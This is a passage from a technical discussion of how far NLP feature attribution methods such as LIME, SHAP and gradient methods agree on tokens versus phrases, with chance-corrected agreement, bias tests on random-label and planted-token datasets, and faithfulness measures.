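| Spans | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The advantage of spans disappears when the baseline uses the same k as the agreement scores. Of the spans that at least one of two methods targets, both target 38% on average, compared with 32% for shuffled scores. The corresponding figures for tokens are 22% and 15%. Methods often still converge on the same phrase, as Kamp and colleagues wrote in 2025 when summarizing the earlier result, but a method would also often converge with a shuffled copy of its own scores.

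The excess of 0.03 is too large to be sampling noise. An agreement score for one input lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.25, and the standard error over 9,824 inputs can't exceed 0.0025.

LIME and Partition SHAP, however, account for roughly two-fifths of the total excess across all 15 pairs. Their agreement is 0.78 on tokens and 0.82 on spans. Without this pair, average agreement is about 0.02 above the baseline on both levels.

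Integrated Gradient's agreement with every other method is below its shuffled baseline. Its highest agreement is 0.59 on tokens and 0.68 on spans, against baselines of 0.60 and 0.69. Gradient × Input exceeds its baseline only with the method it agrees with most, and by only 0.01. Kamp and colleagues conclude that both methods are unreliable.

The comparison is slightly unfair to them. A method's baseline pairs it with a copy of itself, so if it selects many tokens, both selections are large. Integrated Gradient selects 7.3 tokens on average and Partition SHAP 4.5, so chance overlap between them is lower than between Integrated Gradient and its shuffled copy. A reasonable baseline for two methods is halfway between their individual baselines, which for this pair is 0.58 on tokens. Integrated Gradient's scores of 0.58 to 0.59 are then about what chance predicts, not below it. (This problem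 hardly affects the averages in the table, which it changes by about 0.002 for tokens.)

### The same test with the improved threshold

Kamp and colleagues recommend using the mean of the positive scores as the threshold. With this threshold, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient select about half as many tokens, so chance overlap is lower. No method now falls below its baseline for tokens or spans. The paper reports that all methods beat their baselines, but to two decimal places, four of the six only equal the token baseline with at least one other method, and three only equal the span baseline with at least one other method.

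A simple correction makes scores with different baselines easier to compare. If A is a method's agreement and B its baseline, then

corrected agreement = (A − B) / (1 − B)

This is 0 when agreement equals the baseline and 1 when the selections are identical. The table gives this value for each method's highest agreement with any other method.

| Method | Token baseline | Best on tokens | Corrected | Span baseline | Best on spans | Corrected |
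|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

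Every raw score is higher on spans, but after correcting for chance, only Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient gain. If the argument about alternating words is right, Gradient × Input should gain, because it often selects a different word from Vanilla Gradient in the same noun phrase. Rounding can't explain the increase, since Gradient × Input would still rise from 0.09 to 0.10 with the most unfavourable rounding.

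The gain is small, however, and depends on the threshold. When the threshold is the median of the positive scores, Gradient × Input rises from 0.07 to 0.11 and Integrated Gradient from 0.05 to 0.11. When it is the ordinary mean, neither changes by more than 0.01. All three analyses use the same attribution profiles, so the two that agree aren't independent confirmation.

### What the scores show about particular pairs

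The published ranges give only each method's lowest and highest agreement with the others, so the method it agrees with most on tokens may not be the one it agrees with most on spans. The gain for Gradient × Input could therefore come from comparing it with a different method.

The agreement between a few pairs of methods can still be deduced. With the improved threshold, Vanilla Gradient's token agreement with every other method is at least 0.58, and Gradient × Input's is at most 0.58, so their agreement with each other must be 0.58. The same reasoning puts their span agreement at 0.64 or 0.65. These two methods differ most clearly in which tokens they select within noun phrases, so comparing spans should raise their agreement more than that of most pairs.

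The next table repeats the correction for the pairs identified from the ranges, using the midpoint of the two methods' baselines. Vanilla Gradient's closest partner is either LIME or Partition SHAP, which have the same baselines.

| Pair | Tokens | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP and LIME | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vanilla Gradient and its closest partner | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input | 0.06 | 0.05–0.08 |
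| Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradient | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The gain for Gradient × Input nearly disappears here. Its own span baseline is 0.60, but Vanilla Gradient's is 0.64, so their agreement of 0.64 or 0.65 is a smaller gain than the lower baseline suggests. Vanilla Gradient's loss also shrinks, because its partner's baseline is lower than its own. Scores are published to two decimal places, so either pair in the last two rows could have a small gain or a small loss. Gradient × Input may also have a larger gain with a partner that the ranges don't identify.

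Token scores understate how often two methods, such as Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input, point to the same phrase, because they give no credit when the methods pick different words within it. But such cases have little effect on average agreement once it is compared with chance. A higher raw span score is not by itself evidence that two methods agree more on phrases than on words.

### What the correction leaves out

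The shuffled baseline removes all of a method's preferences, including those it shares with other methods. Two methods can therefore exceed the baseline just because both avoid stop words and punctuation. Suppose half the tokens in a 24-token input are neither stop words nor punctuation, and two methods each select four tokens at random, except that an average of 3.2 come from that half. They would share 0.91 tokens on average, compared with 0.67 if they had no preference, and their agreement would be about 0.02 higher. This is close to the average excess that remains when LIME and Partition SHAP are excluded, although it would apply mainly to pairs in which both methods have this preference.

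The correction also assumes that a score of 1 is possible, but it is impossible when dynamic k differs between two methods. With the improved threshold, Gradient × Input selects 3.5 tokens on average and Vanilla Gradient selects 4.6, so their token agreement would be only about 0.88 even if the smaller selection always lay inside the larger.

Some methods give different results when run twice, so another useful reference is the agreement expected between noisy versions of the same result. For rankings, Hwang and colleagues generate pairs by adding random disturbances to one shared order, at several levels of noise. They then check whether two runs of SHAP differ more than these pairs do. This reference shows how well two noisy versions of the same ranking would agree, whereas a shuffled baseline shows the agreement expected between unrelated selections. They warn that exceeding their reference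 does not establish statistical significance.

Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that treating every punctuation mark as a separate span may have influenced the span agreement of methods that often select full stops. If each full stop were attached to the phrase before it, a method that selects the full stop would agree with one that selects a word in that phrase. This would also reduce the number of spans and raise chance agreement, so the baselines would have to be recomputed.

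Kamp and colleagues report that human annotators agree with the methods as much on spans as on tokens. They suggest that this agreement may already reach a ceiling on tokens, because people select parts of the sentence that are far from those the methods select. Since chance agreement is higher on spans, an equal raw score would mean lower agreement relative to chance.

### Larger units in other studies

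Another way to compare words with phrases fairly is to keep the number of words equal. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) did this for explanations that highlighted single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans. Each pair linked the two texts of an input, for instance a phrase in the premise with one in the hypothesis. Since a pair of spans covers more text than a single token, they added tokens to the shorter explanations until all three kinds covered the same number. They also included a random selection of the same size.

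Two transformers, BERT and BART, were tested on SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Explanations with pairs of tokens or spans matched human annotations better than single-token explanations, which often scored below random selection. A phrase-based explanation can therefore look better to people for reasons other than its length.

This supports spans as a form of explanation, but doesn't show that different methods agree on them. Sun and colleagues also formed the spans with an algorithm that groups strongly interacting tokens, so the spans weren't syntactic phrases. The human reference consisted of words that annotators had linked across the two texts, which may favour explanations made of pairs.

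Larger units don't always produce high agreement. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) combined scores for short pieces of audio into scores for whole words. The researchers expected this to smooth out small variations, but the agreement scores never exceeded 0.6. They used a different measure, so this number can't be compared with agreement@k. Methods that alter the input gave much more reliable results when they altered whole words from the start.

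The span comparison by Kamp and colleagues resembles the less successful approach because it groups tokens only after each method has scored them. Grouping afterwards can hide a disagreement about words, but it doesn't change what the methods measure. LIME and Partition SHAP could instead remove or restore whole phrases, which would show each phrase's effect directly. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone investigating a disagreement first check that both methods explain the same model output and score the same units. If LIME scored whole phrases, the gradient methods would have to score them too, which requires a rule for combining token gradients.

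### Two shuffles that would settle the question

According to the claim about alternating words, methods should target the same phrases more often than chance predicts, but select the same word within those phrases less often than chance predicts. Shuffling a whole profile destroys both patterns, so testing each one requires a separate shuffle. The test is simplest at k = 4, where every method selects the same number of tokens.

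Randomly moving each method's selections to other phrases of the same length in the same input would show how much span agreement to expect by chance. If the actual agreement is higher, the methods share more locations than chance predicts. A stricter version would also replace noun phrases only with noun phrases and verb phrases only with verb phrases, so that a shared preference for one type of phrase doesn't count as agreement about location.

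To test the choice of word, one would keep each method's phrases, and the number of tokens it selected in each, but redraw the tokens at random within the phrase. Three outcomes are possible:

- If actual token agreement is lower than after the redraw, the methods have opposite preferences within phrases, as the alternation argument predicts.
- If it is about the same, the methods choose words within a phrase independently of each other.
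- If it is higher, they tend to select the same word, and their token agreement reflects more than a shared location.

In the earlier example, "A man in a suit greets a lady", both methods select the verb, but one adds the nouns and the other the determiners, so token agreement is 0.57 and span agreement is 1. If the selected words were redrawn at random within each phrase, the methods would still share the verb, and in each of the three noun phrases they would select the same word half the time. Token agreement would then average 0.75. The actual 0.57 is clearly lower, as expected for two methods with opposite preferences.

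Moving the selections to random phrases of the same length would give an average span agreement of 0.90, because the sentence has only three two-word phrases and both methods target all of them. So a perfect span score is only slightly above chance here, but the difference within phrases is large.

One sentence can't establish either pattern, but the same calculation over the test set could. Repeating the shuffles many times would also show how much chance agreement varies. In 2025, Kamp and colleagues used a similar procedure to test whether the position of the top-ranked token differed more between training runs than random selection would produce. They simulated ten models that each chose 1,000 positions at random and measured how much the resulting distributions differed, then repeated this a thousand times. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the real differences were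 significantly larger than the simulated ones.

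## Whether the preference comes from the model or the method

If Gradient × Input gives its highest score in a text to "the", the model may really depend on that word, or the method may have given a high score to a word that hardly matters. Comparing the method with others can't show which is true, because several methods can make the same mistake and a method that differs from all the others can be right. Researchers need a test in which they already know which words the model depends on.

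Researchers have used two kinds of test to tell whether a preference comes from the model or the method. Some train a model on random labels, so that no word carries information about the label. Others insert a word that determines the label and check whether the attribution method finds it.

### Random labels on random sequences

In their December 2025 study, revised in February 2026, Kamp and colleagues randomly assigned one of two labels to each sequence in their datasets. One dataset has sequences of 20 tokens, each "table", "the" or a full stop, in random order. A second mixes full stops and commas. A third contains different punctuation marks in random order, each used once. Every dataset has 8,000 sequences for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

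The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on each dataset ten times, with a different random seed each time. As intended, the models did no better than chance, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.55. The researchers then ran the same six methods as in 2024 and recorded only the highest-scoring token of each test sequence. They counted how often each word or punctuation mark scored highest (lexical bias) and how often each position did (position bias).

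All three of their bias measures use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions. If P has the shares pᵢ, Q has the shares qᵢ, and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The three measures are:

- Bias-cons = the average of JS(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) over all 45 pairs of the ten seeds. This shows how much a method's preferences change when only the seed changes. Despite the name, a high value means low consistency.
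- Bias-agg = JS(P, U), where P pools the ten seeds and U is an even split. This shows how far the method's choices are from having no preference.
- Bias-attr = the average of JS(Pₐ, P_b) over the five other methods b. This shows how much method a's choices differ from those of the other methods on the same models.

### Nouns, determiners and full stops

This table gives the lexical Bias-agg on the sequences of "table", "the" and full stops.

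| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Suppose a method favours one of the three tokens and splits its remaining choices equally between the other two. A distance of 0.02 then means the favoured token comes top 36% of the time, barely more than a third. The share rises to 38% at a distance of 0.04, 52% at 0.16 and 68% at 0.30.

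The distance measures how strong a preference is, not whether it is for nouns or determiners. A value of 0.30 could also mean that the method selects one of the three tokens only about 6% of the time and the other two equally often.

The strength of a preference depends on the model as well as the method, so a method's formula alone cannot explain the 2024 results. If the formula for Gradient × Input favoured determiners by itself, it should do so on BERT too, but there it selected the three tokens almost equally often. Vanilla Gradient also uses the same formula on both models, yet its distance rises from 0.04 to 0.30.

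All six methods explained the same ModernBERT networks, but only the four gradient methods had a clear preference, so the model can't be the whole explanation either. LIME and Partition SHAP, which alter the text and measure how the output changes, had almost none. One possible reason is that the network is very sensitive to small changes in one token's embedding but reacts about equally to the removal of any token. In that case, both kinds of method would be accurate, but they would be measuring different things.

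Gradient × Input may have a further problem on ModernBERT, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads. LayerNorm may then leave only a small remainder of each score, and the word-class preference could come from this remainder.

Individual models can have preferences even when the value for the pooled seeds is low. Suppose that on one model a method selects "table" 45% of the time, "the" 25% and the full stop 30%, and that on another the shares of "table" and "the" are swapped. The two distributions are 0.20 apart, but their average is only 0.03 from an even split. Something similar probably happened on BERT. Averaged over all methods and datasets, lexical Bias-cons was 0.19 for BERT and 0.23 for ModernBERT, far more than most of the pooled values for BERT in the table. A user who explains a single model may therefore see a strong preference that another training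 run would reverse.

Random labels are also a limited test because a model can still respond to the tokens when none of them predicts the label. A network that has learned nothing useful still computes its output from the input, and that output may depend more on "table" than on "the". A high score for "table" would then describe the model correctly. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the preferences of model and method, but in their conclusion they expect the bias of the most divergent methods to come from the method itself. Their data support this only where methods differ on the same models.

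### A preference for certain positions

Vanilla Gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On the sequences of full stops and commas, its distance from an even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. A distance of 0.66 would mean that about three-quarters of the top tokens were in one position, if the rest were evenly spread over the other 19. The preferred position on ModernBERT was the start of the sequence, whereas the methods' preferences on BERT were mostly for positions towards the end.

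In the 2024 study, Vanilla Gradient was among the methods closest to the human annotators in the word classes it selected, but it evidently still has a position bias. In SNLI, a preference for the start or end of the input could also affect whether a method selects words from the premise or the hypothesis, even if its word classes look reasonable.

But position bias isn't a fixed property of Vanilla Gradient either. On ModernBERT with the different punctuation marks, it favoured particular marks almost regardless of where they stood (its lexical distance was 0.56 and its position distance only 0.05).

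Across the six methods, ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same amount on the third, but its average lexical bias was higher on all three. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two types of bias. Two models are too few to establish a trade-off, since they also differ in size, training data and how they encode position.

The study also tested whether a method that disagrees with the majority is more likely to be wrong. In all six comparisons for position and four of the six for lexical bias, the method that differed most from the others (highest Bias-attr) was also farthest from an even split (highest Bias-agg). This is weaker support than it seems, because if most methods are close to an even split, a method far from the others must also be far from an even split. Disagreement with the majority also could not reveal a bias that most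 methods share.

### Three sentences in every order

The second experiment used real sentences and a task the models could learn, which was to decide whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each input had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset contained all six orders of every triple. There were 5,400 inputs for training and 600 for testing. Both models reached F1 scores above 0.98.

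Kamp and colleagues reasoned that one of the three sentences would give the strongest signal. Across the six orders, that sentence comes first twice, second twice and last twice. A method that follows this signal should therefore place its top token in each position a third of the time.

On BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts. On ModernBERT, they were almost unbiased for non-causal texts, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03. For causal texts, Partition SHAP had a distance of 0.11 and LIME 0.01. If the other two sentences had equal shares, a distance of 0.11 means that one of the three sentences contained about 46% of the top tokens.

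A preference for the last sentence could accurately reflect the model's behaviour. All three sentences have the same label, so a model that used only the last one could still predict the label correctly every time. The difference between Partition SHAP and LIME is more informative, because both explained the same models. At least one of them was misleading about where the decisive words were, unless removing words in groups and removing them at random reveal different kinds of dependence.

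The researchers did not compute lexical bias for this task, since real sentences have no natural even split between words, but they did look at which words ranked highest. LIME on BERT selected mostly causal verbs, such as "increases" and "weaken". Integrated Gradient on ModernBERT selected some causal verbs, but also determiners, punctuation and topic words such as "climate". The methods selected more function words and punctuation in non-causal texts, which contain no causal markers, so a high score for "the" may sometimes mean only that nothing else in the text stood out.

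### Why removing tokens did not reveal the bias

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether two standard removal-based measures of faithfulness would detect the biases. Let m be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Then

- sufficiency = the average of m(whole input) − m(selected token alone)
- comprehensiveness = the average of m(whole input) − m(input without the selected token)

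If an explanation is faithful, the selected token alone should produce almost the same prediction, so sufficiency should be close to 0. Removing the token should lower the probability, so comprehensiveness should be high.

On the dataset of different punctuation marks, every result was within 0.07 of zero. Vanilla Gradient had by far the strongest lexical bias there, but neither measure distinguished it from the other methods. Kamp and colleagues concluded that the measures can't detect such biases in a model that has failed to learn its task.

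The random labels provide a more specific reason. Suppose that removing a token lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.7 to 0.5, so the model clearly responds to the token. If the correct label is 1, comprehensiveness for this input is 0.2. If the correct label is 0, it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Because the labels are random, both cases are equally common and the average is zero. The measure would miss even a perfect explanation of what the model responds to. Using the label that the model predicts, instead of the correct one, would avoid this cancellation. (A result of 0.07 is larger than chance would normally produce with 1,000 sequences, so the software may not have followed the definition exactly.)

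Newer versions of these measures have another weakness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines measures that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. If a method's scores average 0.6, the test keeps six words out of ten on average. If another method ranks the words identically but its scores are half as large, the test keeps only three. The first method can then look more faithful just because the model received more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

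The correction was applied to Llama and Mistral, two families of text-generating models, in a comparison that included Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input. No method consistently scored best on the corrected version of sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't provide a known correct answer to check the methods against.

### Planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues created known answers in 2021 by adding special tokens to three datasets: the short film-review sentences of SST-2, the longer reviews of IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

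- Single token: one of two special tokens is present, and it determines the label.
- Token in context: the same token determines the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

They then confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that contained a shortcut, models trained with it were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without it were at chance. For each method, they calculated precision@k, the share of its top k tokens that were planted, with k = 1 for the single-token shortcut and k = 2 for the others.

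The next table gives the range over the three datasets. "Gradient norm" is the Euclidean length of the gradient. On BERT, it gave the same precision as Vanilla Gradient, which sums the absolute values of the gradient's components.

| Shortcut | Gradient norm, BERT | Gradient × Input, BERT | Gradient norm, LSTM | Gradient × Input, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.99 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.37–1.00 | 1.00 |
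| Token in context | 0.87–0.99 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.35–0.76 |
| Ordered pair | 0.96–1.00 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.81–0.92 |

On BERT, the gradient norm did far better than Gradient × Input in all nine tests. LIME usually fell between the two, scoring 0.59 to 1.00 when it used 3,000 altered copies of each text. On the LSTM, Gradient × Input beat the gradient norm in seven tests, tied in one and lost in one. A method can therefore be faithful to one network and unreliable on another, even when both have learned the same rule from the same data.

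Gradient × Input averages 0.44 on BERT. If the method always gave the planted tokens the largest scores in magnitude but with a random sign, it would find about half of them, so the sign could account for most of the failures.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. Their test is the best evidence in favour of Vanilla Gradient, but it doesn't necessarily extend to nouns and determiners, because the planted tokens were new to the model's vocabulary and had no word class. The test shows that Vanilla Gradient finds a code word that BERT relies on, but not that it would find "the" if BERT relied on that. The later results on ModernBERT are also a reason not to apply the recommendation to every transformer.

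### Making articles and pronouns decisive

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) made determiners decide the label. They labelled 12,000 beer reviews at random, so that the content no longer predicted the label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. An LSTM with attention then reached over 97% accuracy, which is possible only if it uses the articles.

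Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, with an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs. If attention weights reflected importance, articles should have received nearly all of the weight.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then predict the label from those alone. With one exception, these models selected almost only articles when they could select few words, and almost all of the articles when they could select more. In a harder test, only the articles in one half of each review were informative, and those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The rationale models then often selected uninformative articles along with the informative ones.

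A high score for a determiner can thus be right, and an explanation that highlights the nouns in these reviews would be wrong even if it looked sensible. But Zhou and colleagues tested Vanilla Gradient only on images, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would identify decisive articles in text. They did not test Gradient × Input.

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, came closer by testing both methods on BERT with gendered words. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia pages about popular books and made a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The male version of "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat", for example, uses "he" and "his". The model had to identify the version. The decisive words include nouns such as "aunt", but many are pronouns, and "her" and "his" before a noun are determiners.

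The measure was the share of each method's total score that fell on the decisive words. Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT, and LIME and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) were also in the top three. Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input were not in the top three. But Gradient × Input did best on a small network with one attention layer, trained from scratch.

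This seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues, who found the gradient norm much better than Integrated Gradients on BERT. The difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement. Vanilla Gradient gives every word a positive score, so the scores on irrelevant words add up. Suppose "she" is the right word in a seven-word sentence and receives 30% of the total score, while the other words receive about 12% each. Precision@1 would be perfect because "she" ranks first, but the measure used by Wilming and colleagues would be 0.30.

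Their results also show that the way a model is trained can change which word gets a high score. In one sentence, Gradient × Input gave a high score to "she" when the researchers had retrained BERT's embeddings and final layer, and to the name "Bella" when they had fine-tuned the embeddings and the attention layers. Both versions were more than 96% accurate. Either the second model used the name, or the method misrepresented the model. The test can't show which, because its known answer is which words predict the label in the data, not which of them the model uses.

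### Newer and generative models

Researchers have since run planted-word tests on models that generate text, but mostly without Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on film reviews with planted actors' names, one appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With the names in 0.3% of the training data, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points when a review contained the name associated with the wrong label.

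They then tested how well each method's scores separated these names from neutral ones. LIME and a new method that traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens both did better than Integrated Gradients. Because the test ignored the sign of the scores, a wrong sign can't explain the weaker result for Integrated Gradients.

Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that their method could mislead when a model correctly processes a whole sentence. The method might give the final full stop a high score just because the model has stored information about the sentence there.

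The most recent test, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), covers decision models built on Qwen3.5 that return probabilities instead of text. It applies four methods to 86 cases with planted trigger rules, and all four remove words and observe the change in the output. Under some of the rules, any one of several triggers was enough for the decision. Under these rules, SHAP scores based on probabilities recovered 57–82% of the interactions between pairs of triggers, while SHAP scores based on log-odds recovered 89–100%. Leave-one-out misses such triggers because removing one leaves another that produces the same decision. Agreement with a removal method is therefore not a safe test of a gradient method when a text contains several cues that are each sufficient for the decision.

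Other studies apply gradient methods to generative models, but have no known correct attributions for individual words to check the results against. *TracLLM* (2025) reports that the sum of absolute gradients is noisy and gives sub-optimal results when tracing an output to the passages behind it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares Gradient × Input with other methods on six models, but evaluates it with removal-based measures.

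Word position also affects attribution in these models. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found that the top 10% of words by attribution were mostly among the most recent, both for Gradient × Input and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* found that attribution in Llama-2 and Phi-2 peaked at both the start and the end of the text, with the first peak at least as high as the second. Recent words often help predict the next one, so neither pattern is necessarily an error.

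Two versions of the beer reviews could test both methods on a newer model. The first would keep the labels tied to the articles. The second would assign the articles at random and tie the labels to a noun, for instance by using "beer" in all positive reviews and "drink" in all negative ones. A faithful method should select articles in the first version and the noun in the second. If Gradient × Input selected articles in both, its preference for determiners would come from the method. Vanilla Gradient would be just as wrong if it selected nouns in both, though the mistake would be harder to notice.

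## When the exact token matters and when the phrase is enough

A phrase is a fair unit for comparing two methods if it doesn't matter which of its words the model reacted to. Kamp and colleagues argue that this usually holds in natural language inference because sentences with different labels generally differ by more than one word. They conclude that methods that select the same phrase shouldn't lose points for choosing different words in it. They add that choosing a modifier over its head could make a big difference in other tasks. However, it can make a big difference in natural language inference too.

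### Phrases that turn on one word

The premise "A dog is running through the park" entails "There is a dog in the park" and contradicts "There is no dog in the park." If one method explains the answer "contradiction" by selecting "no" and another by selecting "dog", a span score counts this as full agreement because both words belong to the span "no dog".

But the two explanations suggest different things about the model. If the model compares the sentences properly, it needs both words, and changing "dog" to "cat" should change its answer to "neutral". If it answers "contradiction" whenever it reads "no", the change will make no difference. Only the explanation that selects "no" would lead a user to suspect that the model relies on that word alone.

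According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), words such as "no" and "nobody" are strong signs of contradiction in SNLI, and modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" are associated with the neutral label. Clues of this kind are enough to classify about two-thirds of SNLI correctly, although even the most telling words aren't very frequent. A model can therefore rely on a single word even if few SNLI pairs differ by only one word.

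In another pair, the premise is "A man is washing a red car." and the hypothesis is "A man is washing a blue car." SNLI treats both sentences as describing the same event, so they contradict each other. If one method selects "red" and "blue" and another selects "car" in both sentences, their token agreement is 0.5, the lowest possible score, but their span agreement is 1. Changing "blue" to "red" would turn the contradiction into an entailment, but changing the second "car" to "truck" would leave a contradiction. The two nouns can't explain the answer, because they would be just as prominent if both cars were red.

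Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built 8,193 pairs of this type for *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word, occasionally a short noun phrase, in a premise from the SNLI training data. The swapped words are colours in 699 pairs and numbers, such as "five" and "seven", in 759. Three models trained on SNLI, with no other source of word knowledge, labelled 85–96% of the colour pairs correctly. Nearly everything else in these pairs is identical, so the models must have responded to the colours.

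These pairs would make a good test of attribution methods because the decisive words are known. A method that selects "car" in the colour pairs has identified the wrong word, even if that word is in the right phrase.

Sentiment analysis has similar cases. "A barely watchable film" and "a highly watchable film" are both single noun phrases, but they express opposite opinions. In the first, "barely" is the reason for the negative label, so a method that selects "watchable" instead points to a word that normally counts in a film's favour.

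Sometimes the natural unit is a pair of words. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) examines the sentence "this movie was not bad", which DistilBERT rates as positive with 98.2% confidence. The word "bad" counts against that label on its own, but "not" and "bad" together count in favour of it. However, the chunker leaves this "not" outside any phrase, so if one method picked "not" and another picked "bad", a span comparison would count it as a disagreement. The same comparison can hide a conflict in "no dog".

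For many phrases, the choice of word matters much less. Replacing "the ships" with "some ships" will rarely change an SNLI label, so when a method selects "the", the user probably learns only which phrase to look at. This may be true of most of the determiner–noun phrases that Kamp and colleagues counted, but they did not separate articles from words such as "no". Separate counts would show how many of the differences could affect the label.

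The right unit also depends on the user's question. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, a language model correctly advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer won't eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. But to find out whether the answer depended on tartare being the only dish, the user had to split the sentence about the dish into smaller segments. This also raised the tool's fidelity score, which measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of removing text, from 0.77 to 0.96.

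### Longer phrases make agreement easier

Two methods are more likely to select tokens from the same phrase by chance when phrases are longer. The next table gives the expected span agreement between two random selections of four tokens from a 24-token input divided into phrases of equal length.

| Tokens per phrase | Number of phrases | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.60 |
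| 3 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the whole input is one phrase, so any two methods agree perfectly, even if they select no words in common. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the corrected score is zero divided by zero.

SNLI's chunks average only 1.6 tokens, so the problem is moderate there. It would be worse with full phrases such as "a man in a suit" or clauses from a legal text. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of spans to tokens affects how hard it is to agree, and recommend choosing the unit to suit the task and data.

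### From token scores to phrase scores

Kamp and colleagues mark a phrase if any of its tokens is in the top k. Other rules give the phrase a score of its own. Suppose a method scores the two words of phrase A at +3 and −2, and the same input contains two other phrases:

| Phrase | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −2 | +1 | +0.5 | +3 |
| B | +1, +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
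| C | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Phrase A ranks second by sum, last by mean and first by maximum. The any-token rule depends on the maximum, so at k = 1 it marks only A.

The sum has the clearest meaning for Gradient × Input, where it roughly estimates how much the output would fall if both embeddings shrank to zero together. Vanilla Gradient scores are never negative, so each extra word raises the sum, which gives long phrases an advantage. The mean removes this advantage but lowers a phrase's score if it contains an unimportant article. The maximum avoids both problems but ignores evidence against the label.

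The numbers for phrase A illustrate why Kamp and colleagues object to combining scores. If one method gives the noun +3 and the determiner −2, and another gives the noun −2 and the determiner +3, the sum, mean and maximum are the same for both methods. Any comparison based on these values would show perfect agreement, even though the methods give each word scores of opposite sign. The same objection applies to the any-token rule, which would also mark the phrase for both methods.

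A different approach is to remove the whole phrase and measure how the model's score changes. Say the score for a label is 1 with both words present, −2 without the first and 3 without the second. Removing one word at a time then gives token scores of +3 and −2, which sum to +1. The model's score with both words missing can't be calculated from these token scores. If it is 0, the phrase raised the score by 1, which matches the sum. If it is 2, the phrase lowered the score by 1, and the sum has the wrong sign.

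Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) adapted this idea to gradients. Their method measures the gradient in the direction of all the embeddings in a phrase together, and adds the size of this joint effect to the contributions of the words and smaller phrases inside the phrase. This lets it detect effects that come from a combination of words. But because it adds only sizes, a phrase never scores lower than any of its parts, and the total doesn't show whether the phrase supports or opposes the label.

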